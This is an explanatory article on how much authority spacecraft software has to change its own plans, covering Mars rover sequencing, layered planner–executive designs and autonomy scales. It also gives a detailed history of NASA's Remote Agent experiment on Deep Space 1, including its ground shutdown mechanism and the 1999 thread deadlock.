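# Onboard Replanning Authority in Autonomous Spacecraft

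## Why spacecraft are allowed to change their own plans

Onboard replanning authority is a mission's permission for a spacecraft's software to change what the spacecraft will do, or when, without first asking the ground, meaning the people and computers on Earth that command it. Traditionally, the ground has kept nearly all of this authority. Engineers work out a detailed plan and radio it up, and the spacecraft runs it as written. Since 1999, a handful of missions have let software shift activities in time, drop some of them, or in a few cases build the plan. They did this partly because Earth is sometimes too far away or out of contact when a plan no longer fits the conditions. They also did it because engineers planning in advance can only estimate those conditions, so they have to leave a lot of spare time and resources in the plan.

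### Signal delay and gaps in contact

On 23 May 1999, NASA's technology-test probe Deep Space 1 was 126 million km from Earth (Rayman, 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, so they took seven minutes to cover that distance. If a thruster had stuck at noon, controllers could not have seen any sign of it until 12:07, and a correction could not have reached the probe until 12:14, even if they had diagnosed the fault and written the command instantly.

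The signal delay is much longer at Titan, Saturn's largest moon and the destination of NASA's planned rotorcraft Dragonfly. *Dragonfly Update* (Turtle, 2024) gives Titan's distance from Earth as 8 to 11 astronomical units. One astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which light crosses in a little over eight minutes, so a signal needs roughly 70 to 90 minutes each way. A round trip can take three hours, so a pilot on Earth could not help a rotorcraft that got into trouble in the air.

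Besides signal delay, spacecraft face long periods out of contact with the ground. According to *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, a satellite in low Earth orbit typically gets about eight contacts a day, while some deep-space missions hear from the ground once a week or even once every several weeks. For the satellite, signal delay is negligible and only the gaps between contacts matter. The European standards body ECSS (2025) requires a spacecraft to be able to continue normal operations without the ground for a set number of days. For deep-space missions, that is typically ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, the period when the Sun disrupts the radio link.

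Even during contact with the ground, storage and downlink capacity limit how much engineering data a spacecraft can send, so controllers often judge its condition from sparse and somewhat old records.

### Command sequences and what they cost

A mission can handle all of this without giving its software any authority to replan. The ground team writes a command sequence, a list of commands with set times or conditions, and sends it to the spacecraft, which stores it on board. Every Mars rover mission worked this way until October 2023. Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, is the best-documented case because engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) studied its days in detail to find wasted capacity.

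*A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical driving sol (Martian day). New commands arrive in the morning. A master sequence then takes the rover through blocks of activity: observations before the drive, the drive with some pictures on the way, then pictures of the new surroundings. Lighting and terrain affect how long each activity takes, so planners add spare time to every block. After each block, a set of commands called a "cleanup" ends anything still running before the next block begins.

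The rover sends its results to Earth through passing orbiters, in three to five communication windows a sol, according to the longer report by Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016), *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*. The team cares most about the last window whose data will arrive before the next planning shift, because anything the rover records after that arrives too late to be used in the next plan.

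The team on Earth mostly works daytime hours, and the rover's evening data often arrive too late in the Earth day for the team to use them in a plan for the rover's next morning. Planners therefore limit what the rover may do in the meantime. They are especially wary of letting it drive, since it would leave the place the data describe. Days limited in this way are called "restricted sols", and they made up 41% of Curiosity's mission at the time of the study. They occur because the team plans in one shift a day on Earth and a Martian day is a different length, and have little to do with the signal's travel time.

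Detailed sequences also leave some of a rover's time and energy unused. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) explains that planners must assume the rover's condition through the whole day, so they estimate cautiously. The caution is reasonable, since a drained battery or a cold motor can do real harm. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a case study of Curiosity campaigns in which activities under-ran their predictions by 28% on average. That study, by Gaines and colleagues, covered 67 sols across three campaigns of driving and remote observation but left out sampling, so the figure may not hold for days spent drilling.

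Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that fixed start times and conservative duration estimates leave a rover idle. Suppose ground controllers allow an hour to warm the wheel motors before a drive, but on a mild day the motors are warm after 35 minutes. A rover following a fixed sequence would wait another 25 minutes with its computer running, while one with authority over the start time could begin the drive immediately.

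Curiosity has since been given a little of this authority. It is now allowed to go to sleep early if it finishes its tasks ahead of schedule, which can cut 10 to 20 minutes from a day's activity, according to *NASA engineers give Curiosity Rover more autonomy on Mars*, from the trade outlet Electronic Specifier. The operations staff whom the JPL engineers interviewed had wanted more than this, and suggested, among other things, letting the rover add activities by itself when it had resources to spare.

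### Three layers between a request and a command

To choose a start time, the spacecraft now has to check whether the motors are warm, whether the battery can supply enough power, and what else is scheduled for that time. A common solution divides this work among three layers of software. Tran and colleagues describe the version that ran on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite.

The top layer is the planner, which chooses and schedules activities to meet goals within constraints, on a timescale of tens of minutes. A goal specifies a result and leaves the detailed commands to the software. The middle layer is the executive, which works in seconds. It carries out the plan, issues the commands and checks that each one worked. The bottom layer is the basic flight software, which runs the hardware. It includes fault protection, which detects dangerous conditions and responds with actions that engineers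 prepared beforehand.

To fulfill a request for a picture of a volcano, for example, the planner has to find a time when the satellite passes over the site, then make room for turning the spacecraft, switching the camera on and off, storing the image, and sending it down. If the recorder will be full by then, the plan contains a conflict, meaning it breaks a constraint. The planner changes the plan, perhaps by deleting a less important picture, and checks for conflicts again.

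The executive then expands the activity into individual commands. Before issuing each one, it checks that the conditions for it still hold. Afterwards it checks that the command arrived and, once enough time has passed, that it had the intended effect. If the spacecraft is still turning, the executive can delay the next command, though not indefinitely, because later steps depend on it. The commands go to the flight software, which can reject any that would endanger the spacecraft. If a faulty command starts to swing the instruments towards the Sun, fault protection aborts the turn.

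Information also flows upwards. Sensor readings reach the executive four times a second, and the software combines them with models to produce the state estimate, its working description of the spacecraft and its surroundings. The executive mostly needs the present state, while the planner also needs a forecast, such as how full the recorder will be after two more pictures. The planner revises the plan when new readings differ from the forecast.

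When one layer cannot solve a problem, it passes the problem to the layer above. In Remote Agent, the software that controlled Deep Space 1 for part of a week in May 1999, the executive could request a new plan that still met the mission's goals. If the problem was too serious for that, the software stopped trying to solve it and waited for help from Earth, according to NASA JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

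This arrangement is attractive because every lower layer checks the output of the layer above. But several checks that use the same bad sensor reading can all pass a bad command. ECSS therefore requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors. Tran and colleagues also concede that fault protection is not foolproof, so they did not want the planner to rely on it.

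### Steps of growing authority

Missions have given such software very different amounts of room. It helps to sort the grants by what the software may change.

| Step | What the software may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed times | Nothing in the plan, apart from emergency responses | Curiosity's master sequence |
| Flexible timing | When an activity starts, within limits from the ground | Curiosity going to sleep early |
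| Dropping or reordering | Which of the listed activities run, and in what order | Perseverance fitting in optional observations when energy allows |
| Planning for given goals | The activities themselves, as long as they serve the ground's goals | Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 |
| Generating new goals | What the spacecraft is trying to achieve | Earth Observing-1 requesting a new observation after analysing an image on board |

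Missions did not take these steps in order. Remote Agent built whole plans in 1999, and in 2003 Earth Observing-1 began flying software that could add its own observation requests. The planner that took over scheduling the Perseverance rover's day in October 2023 mostly moves, adds and drops activities that people have already specified, but Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that it revises the schedule an average of 16 times a day. A planner on a lower step can easily have more responsibility. Remote Agent ran for a few days as an experiment, whereas Perseverance's planner routinely runs a multi-billion-dollar rover.

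One argument for giving spacecraft more authority comes from *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), which proposes spacecraft that can reconfigure themselves on worlds nobody has visited before. It argues that the number of possible states would soon exceed what people could manage through a slow and intermittent link. The proposal is for future missions and is little evidence of what current ones need. The case against more authority is mostly about how much could be lost. A spacecraft costs hundreds of millions of dollars, often has parts that exist nowhere else, and may not be replaced for years.

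### Published scales, and what they leave out

ECSS has a shorter scale with four levels: real-time ground control, pre-planned operations, "adaptive" operations (where events on board trigger responses), and goal-oriented replanning. Flexible timing and dropping activities both fit roughly under "adaptive". The top level does not distinguish between goals from the ground and goals the software generates.

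*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) sets out a newer scale based on which actions need approval. Its levels run from 0 to 5 and are modelled on those for self-driving cars. At Level 0, the spacecraft can do nothing independently except enter safe mode, a minimal state in which it waits for help. At Level 1, it also keeps the ground informed about its situation. At Level 2, its software forecasts risks and works out how to mitigate them but has no authority to act. At Level 3, the software may carry out those mitigations without approval but must still submit plans for the wider mission. At Level 4, it also executes mission plans and reports what it did. At Level 5, it sets the mission's parameters itself, and people check on it occasionally.

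The important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. Suppose the software predicts that the battery will be flat by morning and works out that cancelling one observation would prevent this. At Level 2, it sends the suggestion to Earth, which is useless if the next contact comes after the battery is flat. At Level 3, it cancels the observation itself. The software's reasoning could be identical at both levels, and only its permission differs. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) defines authority as "the ability to control its analysis, organizing, deciding, and acting", which rather blurs this distinction, since software can be able to do something without having permission to do it.

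The scale is also hard to apply to real spacecraft. Perseverance's planner reschedules observations without human approval, which suggests Level 3 or higher, but people still write the list of activities it works from. Baker and Phillips intend the levels for lawmakers, officials and the public, and acknowledge that the descriptions contain undefined terms and offer little help to people who design or build these systems.

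Three questions are more useful than a single number for comparing actual missions: what the software may change, who or what can veto the change, and how the ground takes back control. The steps in the table cover only the first. On Earth Observing-1, the planner could change a great deal, but both the executive and the underlying flight software could reject its commands. A planner with the same reach but no such checks would be on the same step, even though it would be much riskier to fly.

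Ground controllers need a way to take control back from autonomy software. On Earth Observing-1, all commands from that software passed through a software bridge, and the ground could order the bridge to block them or to shut the autonomy software down. ECSS more generally requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and that in normal operation a function switched off by the ground stay off until the ground restores it. However, an order from the ground could take 90 minutes to reach a spacecraft at Titan, and days on a mission with weekly contacts, so only a veto mechanism already on board can stop something that happens quickly.

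## How Remote Agent divided control of Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1 launched in October 1998 with a small program to start and stop Remote Agent. Engineers radioed up Remote Agent later, as one compressed file. Remote Agent ran on top of flight software that could fly the probe without it.

NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built Remote Agent in four parts: a planner, an executive, a mission manager that stored the goals, and Livingstone, which inferred the hardware's condition and suggested repairs. According to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues in *Remote Agent Experiment*, it differed from ordinary flight software mainly in that programmers wrote models of the spacecraft's parts and flight rules instead of a response to each situation. General-purpose search programs then used those models to find a response that would work.

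### From goals to commands

A planning cycle began with the mission profile, a file of goals that people wrote on the ground and stored on board. For the experiment, the profile contained only two goals. Remote Agent was to spend an hour a day on navigation and run the probe's ion engine for at most 12 hours. The Deep Space 1 project set the 12-hour limit because it wanted the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July 1999.

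*Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes the full design, of which Deep Space 1 flew a subset. A profile could in principle cover an entire mission, but the paper gives two reasons for planning only part of it at a time. The computing needed typically grows exponentially with the number of goals, and nobody can predict when equipment will degrade or recover. The profile therefore contains markers, called waypoints, that divide the mission into planning periods. These might last a few hours during a busy encounter and several days during a quiet cruise. A waypoint can also limit what the spacecraft uses before reaching it, for example to 10 kg of fuel, so that early activities leave enough for later ones.

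The mission manager selected the goals for the next period and combined them with the executive's forecast of the spacecraft's state at the start of that period. The planner then added the remaining activities. Its model specified that navigation required pictures of certain asteroids, so it queried the navigation software for which ones to use. The camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added a turn, and the attitude control software supplied its duration. Other rules prohibited pictures while the engine was thrusting and turns during contact with Earth. Thrusting also drew about 2,400 watts, and the planner had to keep total power use below what the solar panels were expected to supply.

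When the planner reached a dead end, it went back to its most recent choice and tried another. If the goals could not all fit, it could reject those with low priority.

The plans were small by a ground team's standards, with 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out and 90 to 134 constraints, but each took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. Bernard and colleagues concede that this made the planner too slow for anything that needed an answer within seconds or a few minutes. It built each plan from scratch, whereas the planner that later flew on Earth Observing-1 repaired its existing plan. Remote Agent scheduled time for planning as it did for any other activity, so that the next plan would be ready before the current one ran out and the spacecraft would not sit idle.

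The executive then turned the plan into commands. Dorais, Kurien and Rajan explain in *Remote Agent Demonstration* that the executive treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain period, such as keeping a device on. If the device switched off during that period, the executive would issue whatever commands were needed to turn it back on. An ordinary command sequence would have sent the "on" command once and continued to the next item.

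### Plans with room for delay

The planner gave each activity a range of permitted start and end times, and the executive chose the actual times as events unfolded. The planner arranged activities on parallel timelines, such as one for the camera and another for where the spacecraft pointed, and linked activities across them. For example, the camera could take a picture only while the spacecraft was pointing at the target.

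In this invented example, times are in minutes from the start of the plan. The spacecraft has to turn to an asteroid, photograph it, and turn back to Earth for a contact that begins at minute 80.

| Activity | Shortest duration | Longest duration | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to the asteroid | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Take pictures | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Turn to Earth | 15 | 25 | 80 |

The pictures must be finished by minute 55 because the turn to Earth could take 25 minutes.

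Suppose the first turn ends at minute 18 and the executive immediately starts taking pictures. The pictures would normally take 20 minutes, but the camera stops responding and resetting it takes another 10, so they finish at minute 48. The executive then starts the turn to Earth 10 minutes later than it otherwise would have. Even if that turn is slow, the spacecraft is pointing at Earth by minute 73 without a new plan.

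Suppose the first turn takes 25 minutes and the reset takes 15. Taking the pictures would then last 35 minutes, within the limit of 45, but would not finish until minute 60. Either delay alone would have been harmless, but together they cause the activity to fail at minute 55, its latest end time, and the executive abandons the rest of the plan.

A sequence with fixed times would have had to start the pictures at minute 25, in case the turn was slow. On the day the turn took 18 minutes, that would have wasted seven minutes and left only 10 minutes for camera trouble instead of 17. A flexible plan has the same total time, but it lets each activity use time that the previous one did not need.

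### How Livingstone diagnosed a fault

The executive needed an estimate of the spacecraft's state to know whether an activity had worked. Sensors alone could not always provide one, because sensors can fail and many parts of a spacecraft have no sensor of their own.

Livingstone described the hardware in terms of modes, the conditions a component could be in. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, among others. For each type of component, engineers wrote down the normal modes, the failure modes, and the sensor readings expected in each. They deliberately kept these descriptions rough. For example, Livingstone needed only to distinguish a zero current from a nonzero one, not to use an exact value such as 0.3 amps.

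When the executive sent a command to turn on the camera, Livingstone received a copy. Starting from its previous estimate, it predicted that the switch sensor would read "on" and that current would be flowing. If the readings matched, it confirmed to the executive that the camera was on. If not, it searched for the most likely combination of modes consistent with the commands and the readings.

Suppose the switch sensor reads "off" but the current sensor shows current flowing. A broken switch sensor would explain both readings. If the switch had instead failed to close, the current sensor would also have to be wrong. If the model assigns these failures about equal probabilities, Livingstone diagnoses a broken switch sensor, because one failure is more likely than two. Under a simple rule that relied on the switch sensor, the spacecraft would have tried to turn on a camera that was already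 on.

The number of possible mode combinations makes diagnosis difficult. The Deep Space 1 model included 12 switches with seven modes each and 12 switch sensors with four modes each, which alone allow more than 10<sup>17</sup> combinations. Livingstone tried the most likely combinations first and used each contradiction to skip others that would fail for the same reason. It could also diagnose parts that no sensor measured directly. For example, it could infer which thrusters had failed from the direction the spacecraft drifted off its intended attitude.

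All of this depended on the model. The search was guaranteed to cover every possibility in the model, but not everything that could happen. The engineers partly allowed for this by giving most components an "unknown" mode, so that Livingstone could report a failure they had not anticipated. Livingstone was also weak at handling ambiguous evidence. After the flight, the team developed a version that tracked several likely states at once and re-examined earlier commands when new readings ruled those states out.

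### The order of responses to a failure

Remote Agent tried to fix problems with as little disruption to the plan as possible. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes the responses available when an activity failed.

The executive could first try another method, since its procedures often included more than one way to reach the same result. Sometimes resending the command was enough.

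The executive could also request a recovery from Livingstone, which used its diagnostic model to search for the least demanding set of commands that would restore what the activity needed. Livingstone recommended one action at a time. The executive carried it out, Livingstone checked the new readings, and if the problem remained, it could recommend another. The activity stayed open throughout, so a recovery that finished before the latest end time affected the plan only by delaying some start times.

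Recoveries on Deep Space 1 could have side effects. The mechanism that aimed the engine and the one that turned the solar panels communicated with the main computer through the same electronics board. If the engine mechanism stopped responding, switching the board off and on again might fix it, but the spacecraft would temporarily lose control of its solar panels. Whether that was acceptable depended on what else the spacecraft was doing, so a recovery had to take the rest of the plan into account.

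If no recovery worked, or time ran out, the executive aborted the plan. It ended the running activities cleanly, put the spacecraft into a stable standby mode, and requested a new plan. The request included the spacecraft's current state, so if the camera had become unusable, the planner would produce a plan that met the goals as well as possible without it. The executive then left standby and started the new plan.

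Unlike in safe mode, Remote Agent would normally resume work from standby without waiting for the ground. The rest of the flight software did not treat standby as a fault. However, the spacecraft did nothing useful during the 50 to 90 minutes that planning took, so the smaller repairs were well worth attempting. In the full design, if the planner could not produce a plan either, the spacecraft would remain in standby until the ground intervened.

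On conventional missions, engineers usually reserved the ability to carry on after a fault for critical events, because working out responses to every fault was expensive. For Cassini's entry into orbit around Saturn, for example, they designed a special sequence that could restart the engine burn with a backup engine. Remote Agent attempted to make this ability general enough for routine operations.

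### What the ground kept

The first prototype, in 1995, had no ground interface. Its developers tested it on a simulated Saturn arrival, where help from Earth would have come too late, so they automated as much as they could. According to Pell and colleagues, this changed once the team began working with operators on a real mission. The operators wanted to use the planner in some situations and command the spacecraft directly in others. They also wanted to correct the software's diagnoses and to force the spacecraft into a predictable state while they examined a problem.

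Ground operators kept control of the goals and could add, change or delete them by sending commands to edit the mission profile. They could also choose how much of the planning to leave to the spacecraft. They could send only goals, a partly finished plan for the planner to complete, or a finished plan for the executive to carry out. They could also bypass the planner with a conventional command sequence, or send individual commands directly to the flight software.

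Mixing these approaches meant that operators no longer knew roughly what the spacecraft was doing at any given time, as they would under a fixed sequence. The executive chose when activities ran, so a command from Earth could arrive during almost any of them. The designers therefore treated goal changes and direct commands differently. A change to the goals normally took effect only when the mission manager prepared the next planning period, so it could not disrupt the plan already running. To apply it sooner, an operator had to order the executive to abandon the current plan and make a new one. Direct commands took effect immediately, but nothing checked them against the plan, so operators were responsible for any clash.

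The full design also let ground operators overrule Livingstone. If they thought a data recorder was wearing out, they could declare it unusable to save it for an important observation, and later declare it usable again. Once Livingstone had declared a device failed, only a message from the ground could bring it back into use. If that message was wrong, Remote Agent would only lose some time trying the device and finding the fault again.

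### The RAX manager and the power to stop

The RAX manager, named after the Remote Agent Experiment, launched with Deep Space 1 as part of the probe's flight software. Every message between Remote Agent and the rest of that software passed through it. The manager discarded messages meant for Remote Agent when Remote Agent was not running, so the other programs did not have to check before sending them.

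The manager handled a start message, a stop message for a normal ending, and an abort message for when something went wrong. When ending a run, it cut off all communication between Remote Agent and the flight software before stopping the Remote Agent program, so a malfunctioning program could not issue more commands during shutdown.

Either ground controllers or the probe's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. The engineers set Remote Agent to react to faults at slightly lower thresholds than fault protection did, so that it could try to solve a problem first. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault directly. Livingstone could also request an end to the experiment, for example if it detected the power system in a state the experiment did not cover.

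Nayak and colleagues reasoned that, with this safety net in place, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too many resources or by issuing improper commands. The project limited Remote Agent in advance to 32 MB of the computer's 128 MB of memory and up to 45% of its 20 MHz processor. Remote Agent needed the full 45% only while planning, and about 20% the rest of the time. It also ran at a lower priority than the program that executed ordinary command sequences. When the project set these limits, nobody was sure that Remote Agent could meet them. The team had to strip unneeded parts out of its programming environment, and in ground tests memory use peaked at about 29 MB.

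Improper commands were harder to rule out, since a shutdown cannot undo a command that has already taken effect. The project reduced this risk by limiting Remote Agent's control to the engine, the camera, navigation, attitude and some power switches, and by requiring every turn it planned to keep the solar panels facing the Sun.

The project's managers had good reason to want a way to stop the experiment. Remote Agent was only one of 12 technologies that Deep Space 1 was testing, and the asteroid encounter was two months away. Remote Agent had been part of the probe's main flight software, but in March 1997 the project adopted software based on that of the Mars Pathfinder lander and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. When asked that August what would persuade a future mission to use it, the project manager, David Lehman, replied with a list of questions. In one, he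 noted that flight software was already hard to test and that adding Remote Agent should make it harder.

Bernard and colleagues argue that the risk was no different in kind from that of ordinary attitude control or fault protection, which also act on the spacecraft's current state without waiting for orders. This is partly true, but an attitude controller makes the same sort of adjustment repeatedly, while a planner can produce a plan that nobody has seen before. They also acknowledge that no method yet existed for describing how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, which made it difficult to specify the limits within which it would act correctly. The spacecraft team trusted the planner least of all the technologies in Remote Agent.

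Ground testing could reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, so the managers needed to know they could stop the software if it did something unexpected. Nayak and colleagues say that the tight control the RAX manager provided was important in convincing the project.

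## What happened when Remote Agent flew in May 1999

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 twice in the week of 17 May 1999, for 29 hours and then for six, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). Ground controllers ended the first run early because the executive had stopped carrying out its plan while the ion engine was running.

### A shorter experiment than planned

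In 1997 the team had designed two scenarios. In the first, which lasted 12 hours, Remote Agent would carry out a plan made on the ground and not use the ion engine. This was meant to build the project's confidence before the second, a six-day run with planning on board. In March 1999, the project asked the team not to switch off the camera because it was worried about the effect on temperatures. The six-day scenario switched the camera off three times and ran the engine for about four days, far more than the project now allowed, so the team replaced it with a two-day scenario. The team had already planned to simulate a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. According to Nayak and colleagues, it got around the camera restriction by leaving that fault active for the whole run, so that Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

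The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May. On 6 May, while operators were uploading the Remote Agent files, the probe's fault protection detected a problem and put the probe into a safe configuration. Remote Agent was not yet running. A transmission from Earth had broken off just beforehand, and Rayman wrote nine days later that engineers were still investigating whether the two events were connected. Operators restored normal cruise on 7 May, but the probe had deleted a software change that Remote Agent needed, so they had to send the change again.

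Full recovery took about a week, time the operators had also needed to prepare for the July asteroid encounter. The project took back the third week for that work, leaving only the week of 17 May for the experiment. It agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day one. Nayak and colleagues call this strong evidence of the project's confidence in the software, but they also say the project wanted to leave as much time as possible for the more important test.

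### The first day

At 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May, a message from the probe confirmed that Remote Agent had started. As the planner worked on its first plan, engineers followed its search on a graph, where a search without dead ends appears as a straight diagonal line. The line bent away from the diagonal because the planner was undoing its choices much more often than it had in the previous day's test on a ground computer that engineers thought matched the probe.

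They eventually traced the difference to the file listing asteroids to photograph. The probe's copy didn't match the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan, which Bernard and colleagues count as evidence that it could handle last-minute changes to its goals. That seems fair, but it also means the final rehearsal had tested the wrong problem without anyone realising.

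The team then simulated the camera fault by feeding Remote Agent false readings. Remote Agent tried several times to switch the camera off, then abandoned the plan, and the planner made a new one that allowed for the camera's continued use of power. Following the second plan, the probe turned to each asteroid and photographed it while out of contact with Earth. It then turned to the direction needed for thrusting and started the ion engine.

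### How two threads came to wait for each other

At about 7 am on Tuesday, engineers saw that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop thrusting. Other parts of Remote Agent were still active, and the probe was healthy. With no emergency, the operators left the software running and sent the executive low-level commands to find out what state it was in. They avoided anything that might disturb the evidence. Remote Agent was written in Lisp, and Garret (2002) recalls in *Lisping at JPL* that having an interactive Lisp interpreter on the probe helped enormously, because engineers could send it an expression and get back the result.

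A ground command ended the run at 4:10 pm, according to a JPL statement in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Rayman reported that the engine shut down through a back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when starting it. JPL's count of 29 hours therefore includes at least nine in which the executive was not carrying out its plan.

By late that afternoon, the team had found the cause. In its press release, JPL credited Remote Agent with providing all the clues, but in its technical accounts, the team described engineers gathering the information themselves and tracing the fault to a mistake in the executive's code.

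The executive consisted of many threads, which are tasks that take turns using the processor. Two of them coordinated by sending each other signals. A signal could wake a thread that was waiting but had no effect on one that was busy. To avoid missing signals, the programmers gave each type of signal a counter that went up by one whenever a thread sent it. Before waiting, a thread compared the counter with the value it had stored earlier. If the values differed, a signal had arrived in the meantime, and the thread continued without waiting.

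The faulty code appears in a paper by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Suppose that the counter stands at 7 and the first thread has also stored a 7. The failure then goes like this:

1. The first thread compares the two numbers. They match, so its next step is to wait.
2. Before it takes that step, the processor switches to the second thread, which sends a signal. The counter goes up to 8, but the first thread is not yet waiting, so the signal does not wake it.
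3. The second thread starts waiting for a signal from the first.
4. The first thread resumes where it left off. It has already compared the numbers and does not do so again, so it starts waiting for a signal that has come and gone.

The threads are now deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other can send. The code did not put the comparison and the start of the wait in a critical section, a stretch of instructions that other threads cannot interrupt. If it had, the second thread could have sent its signal only before or after both steps. The first thread would then have either read an 8 and continued, or started waiting and been woken by the signal.

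Programmers call this error a race condition because the result depends on which thread acts first. The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of ground runs. Havelund and colleagues explain that testers cannot control when the processor switches threads, and that small differences in the operating environment affect the timing. Testers may therefore learn little about the timings that will occur in flight by repeating a test many times on the ground.

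Remote Agent's usual responses to failure could not begin because the executive, which was supposed to start them, had stopped. Livingstone's models described the probe's hardware, which was working properly. Simpler safeguards protected the probe, namely the back-up command to the engine and the ground's ability to end the run.

### A new scenario without the patch

The team quickly wrote a patch for the error and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, then tested the two together overnight. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it had not been tested enough.

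The patch was riskier than the new scenario, though both were about a day old. The scenario only gave the existing software different goals, which it was built to accept. The patch would have changed the executive's code, which could have had side effects, and there was no time to repeat the full set of tests. In the months before the flight, the boards that reviewed changes to Remote Agent had often made the same choice, leaving a known bug in place and arranging the scenario to avoid it.

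That method could not fully work for a race condition, which depends on timing as well as on the goals. The project relied instead on the judgment that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. That judgment rested on the ground runs, about 3,000 by JPL's count, which had given no warning of the first deadlock. If those runs had been representative of the flight, the absence of a deadlock in them would suggest a chance of less than about one in a thousand per run, yet it happened on the first flight.

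The better argument for going ahead was that the deadlock's consequences were known and mild. It had left the probe safe, and ground controllers had been able to stop the software. The team had also tested a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives if the deadlock recurred.

Garret later wrote that the team was able to "debug and fix" the error during the experiment. The accounts from 1999 support only the debugging. Rayman wrote on the Wednesday that there was not enough time to fix the bug and that it would remain.

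The second run began on Friday morning, 21 May, with three more simulated failures. When an electronics unit appeared to stop working, Remote Agent reactivated it. When a sensor gave a false reading, Remote Agent correctly traced the fault to the sensor instead of the device being measured. When one of the small thrusters that control the probe's orientation appeared to be stuck closed, Remote Agent switched to a control mode that did not need that thruster.

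An unplanned problem arose during the ion engine's start-up. The engine responded correctly to one of the preparatory commands, but the confirmation message was lost somewhere between the flight software and the RAX manager. This left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. Without the confirmation, Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence and continued with the rest of its plan, so the engine never thrusted as planned.

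Bernard and colleagues say that nobody determined why the message was lost. The team had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the readings at regular intervals could have prevented the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment. The wrong estimate was harmless because it led Remote Agent to leave the engine alone, and nothing else in the scenario depended on thrusting. Losing a message that the engine had started could have caused more trouble, since other activities, such as taking pictures, had to wait until the engine was off.

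### What model checking found before and after the flight

NASA researchers had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive two years earlier. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues examined the executive's core services with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every order in which the threads of a simplified program can run and reports any order that breaks a stated rule, whereas an ordinary test tries only the order that happens to occur.

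The researchers focused on how the executive kept tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on, for example, first had to lock that condition so no other task could turn it off. A monitoring thread compared these locks with a database of the probe's actual state. If a locked condition failed, the thread was supposed to interrupt the tasks that relied on it. The researchers checked that every task released its locks before ending, and that tasks always ended if a condition they depended on failed.

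They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and each check took at most 20 seconds. They found five errors. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

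One of the errors that broke the second rule was in the monitoring thread. The thread compared the locks with the database and, if they matched, checked its counters for new events. If there were none, it waited. If a condition failed between the check and the wait, the thread missed the signal and kept waiting. The researchers recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section, which the code that failed in flight lacked.

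The 1997 analysis could not have caught the flight error, because programmers wrote that part of the executive after the analysis ended. The researchers were also evaluating the method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check all of Remote Agent. Still, someone made the same mistake in new code, even though the project had a precise description of it and its remedy two years before the experiment.

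After the deadlock, the same research group tried to find the cause independently. On Friday 21 May, the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's source code, and the group knew only that the error involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who weren't told what the first readers suspected, wrote a simplified version in Java, which Java PathFinder translated for SPIN. By Sunday morning the group had found the deadlock.

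People narrowed the code down before running the model checker, so it did not search the whole executive. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that the tools of the time could have found the error before flight without such a clue.

Bernard and colleagues drew a similar lesson about their own testing. They had concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and tested the programs that used those models only as a side effect. They recommended formally checking the programs' logic, and argued that this would be worth the expense because many missions could reuse the programs unchanged.

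### The claim that Remote Agent met every objective

JPL announced that the experiment had met 100% of its objectives. This is accurate by the project's own definition, which listed abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board, replanning after a failure and accepting new goals from the ground, but did not specify how reliably Remote Agent had to do them. The engine burn that did not happen on Friday did not affect the result, because Remote Agent had started the engine earlier in the week.

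The flight is much weaker evidence that a mission could have relied on Remote Agent. Engineers simulated all four hardware faults it handled, and chose them in advance. The tests were still useful because Remote Agent could not distinguish the false readings from real ones and had to diagnose and respond to the faults on a working spacecraft. But the engineers had also written the models Remote Agent used for diagnosis, so the tests could reveal little about failures nobody had thought to include.

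The unplanned problems came from software and data. The planner handled the unexpected asteroid file without help. Remote Agent could not recover from its own deadlock, and the lost message made it miss a planned activity. Thirty-five hours is too short to estimate a failure rate, but two failures in that time would have worried any mission team considering the software for routine use.

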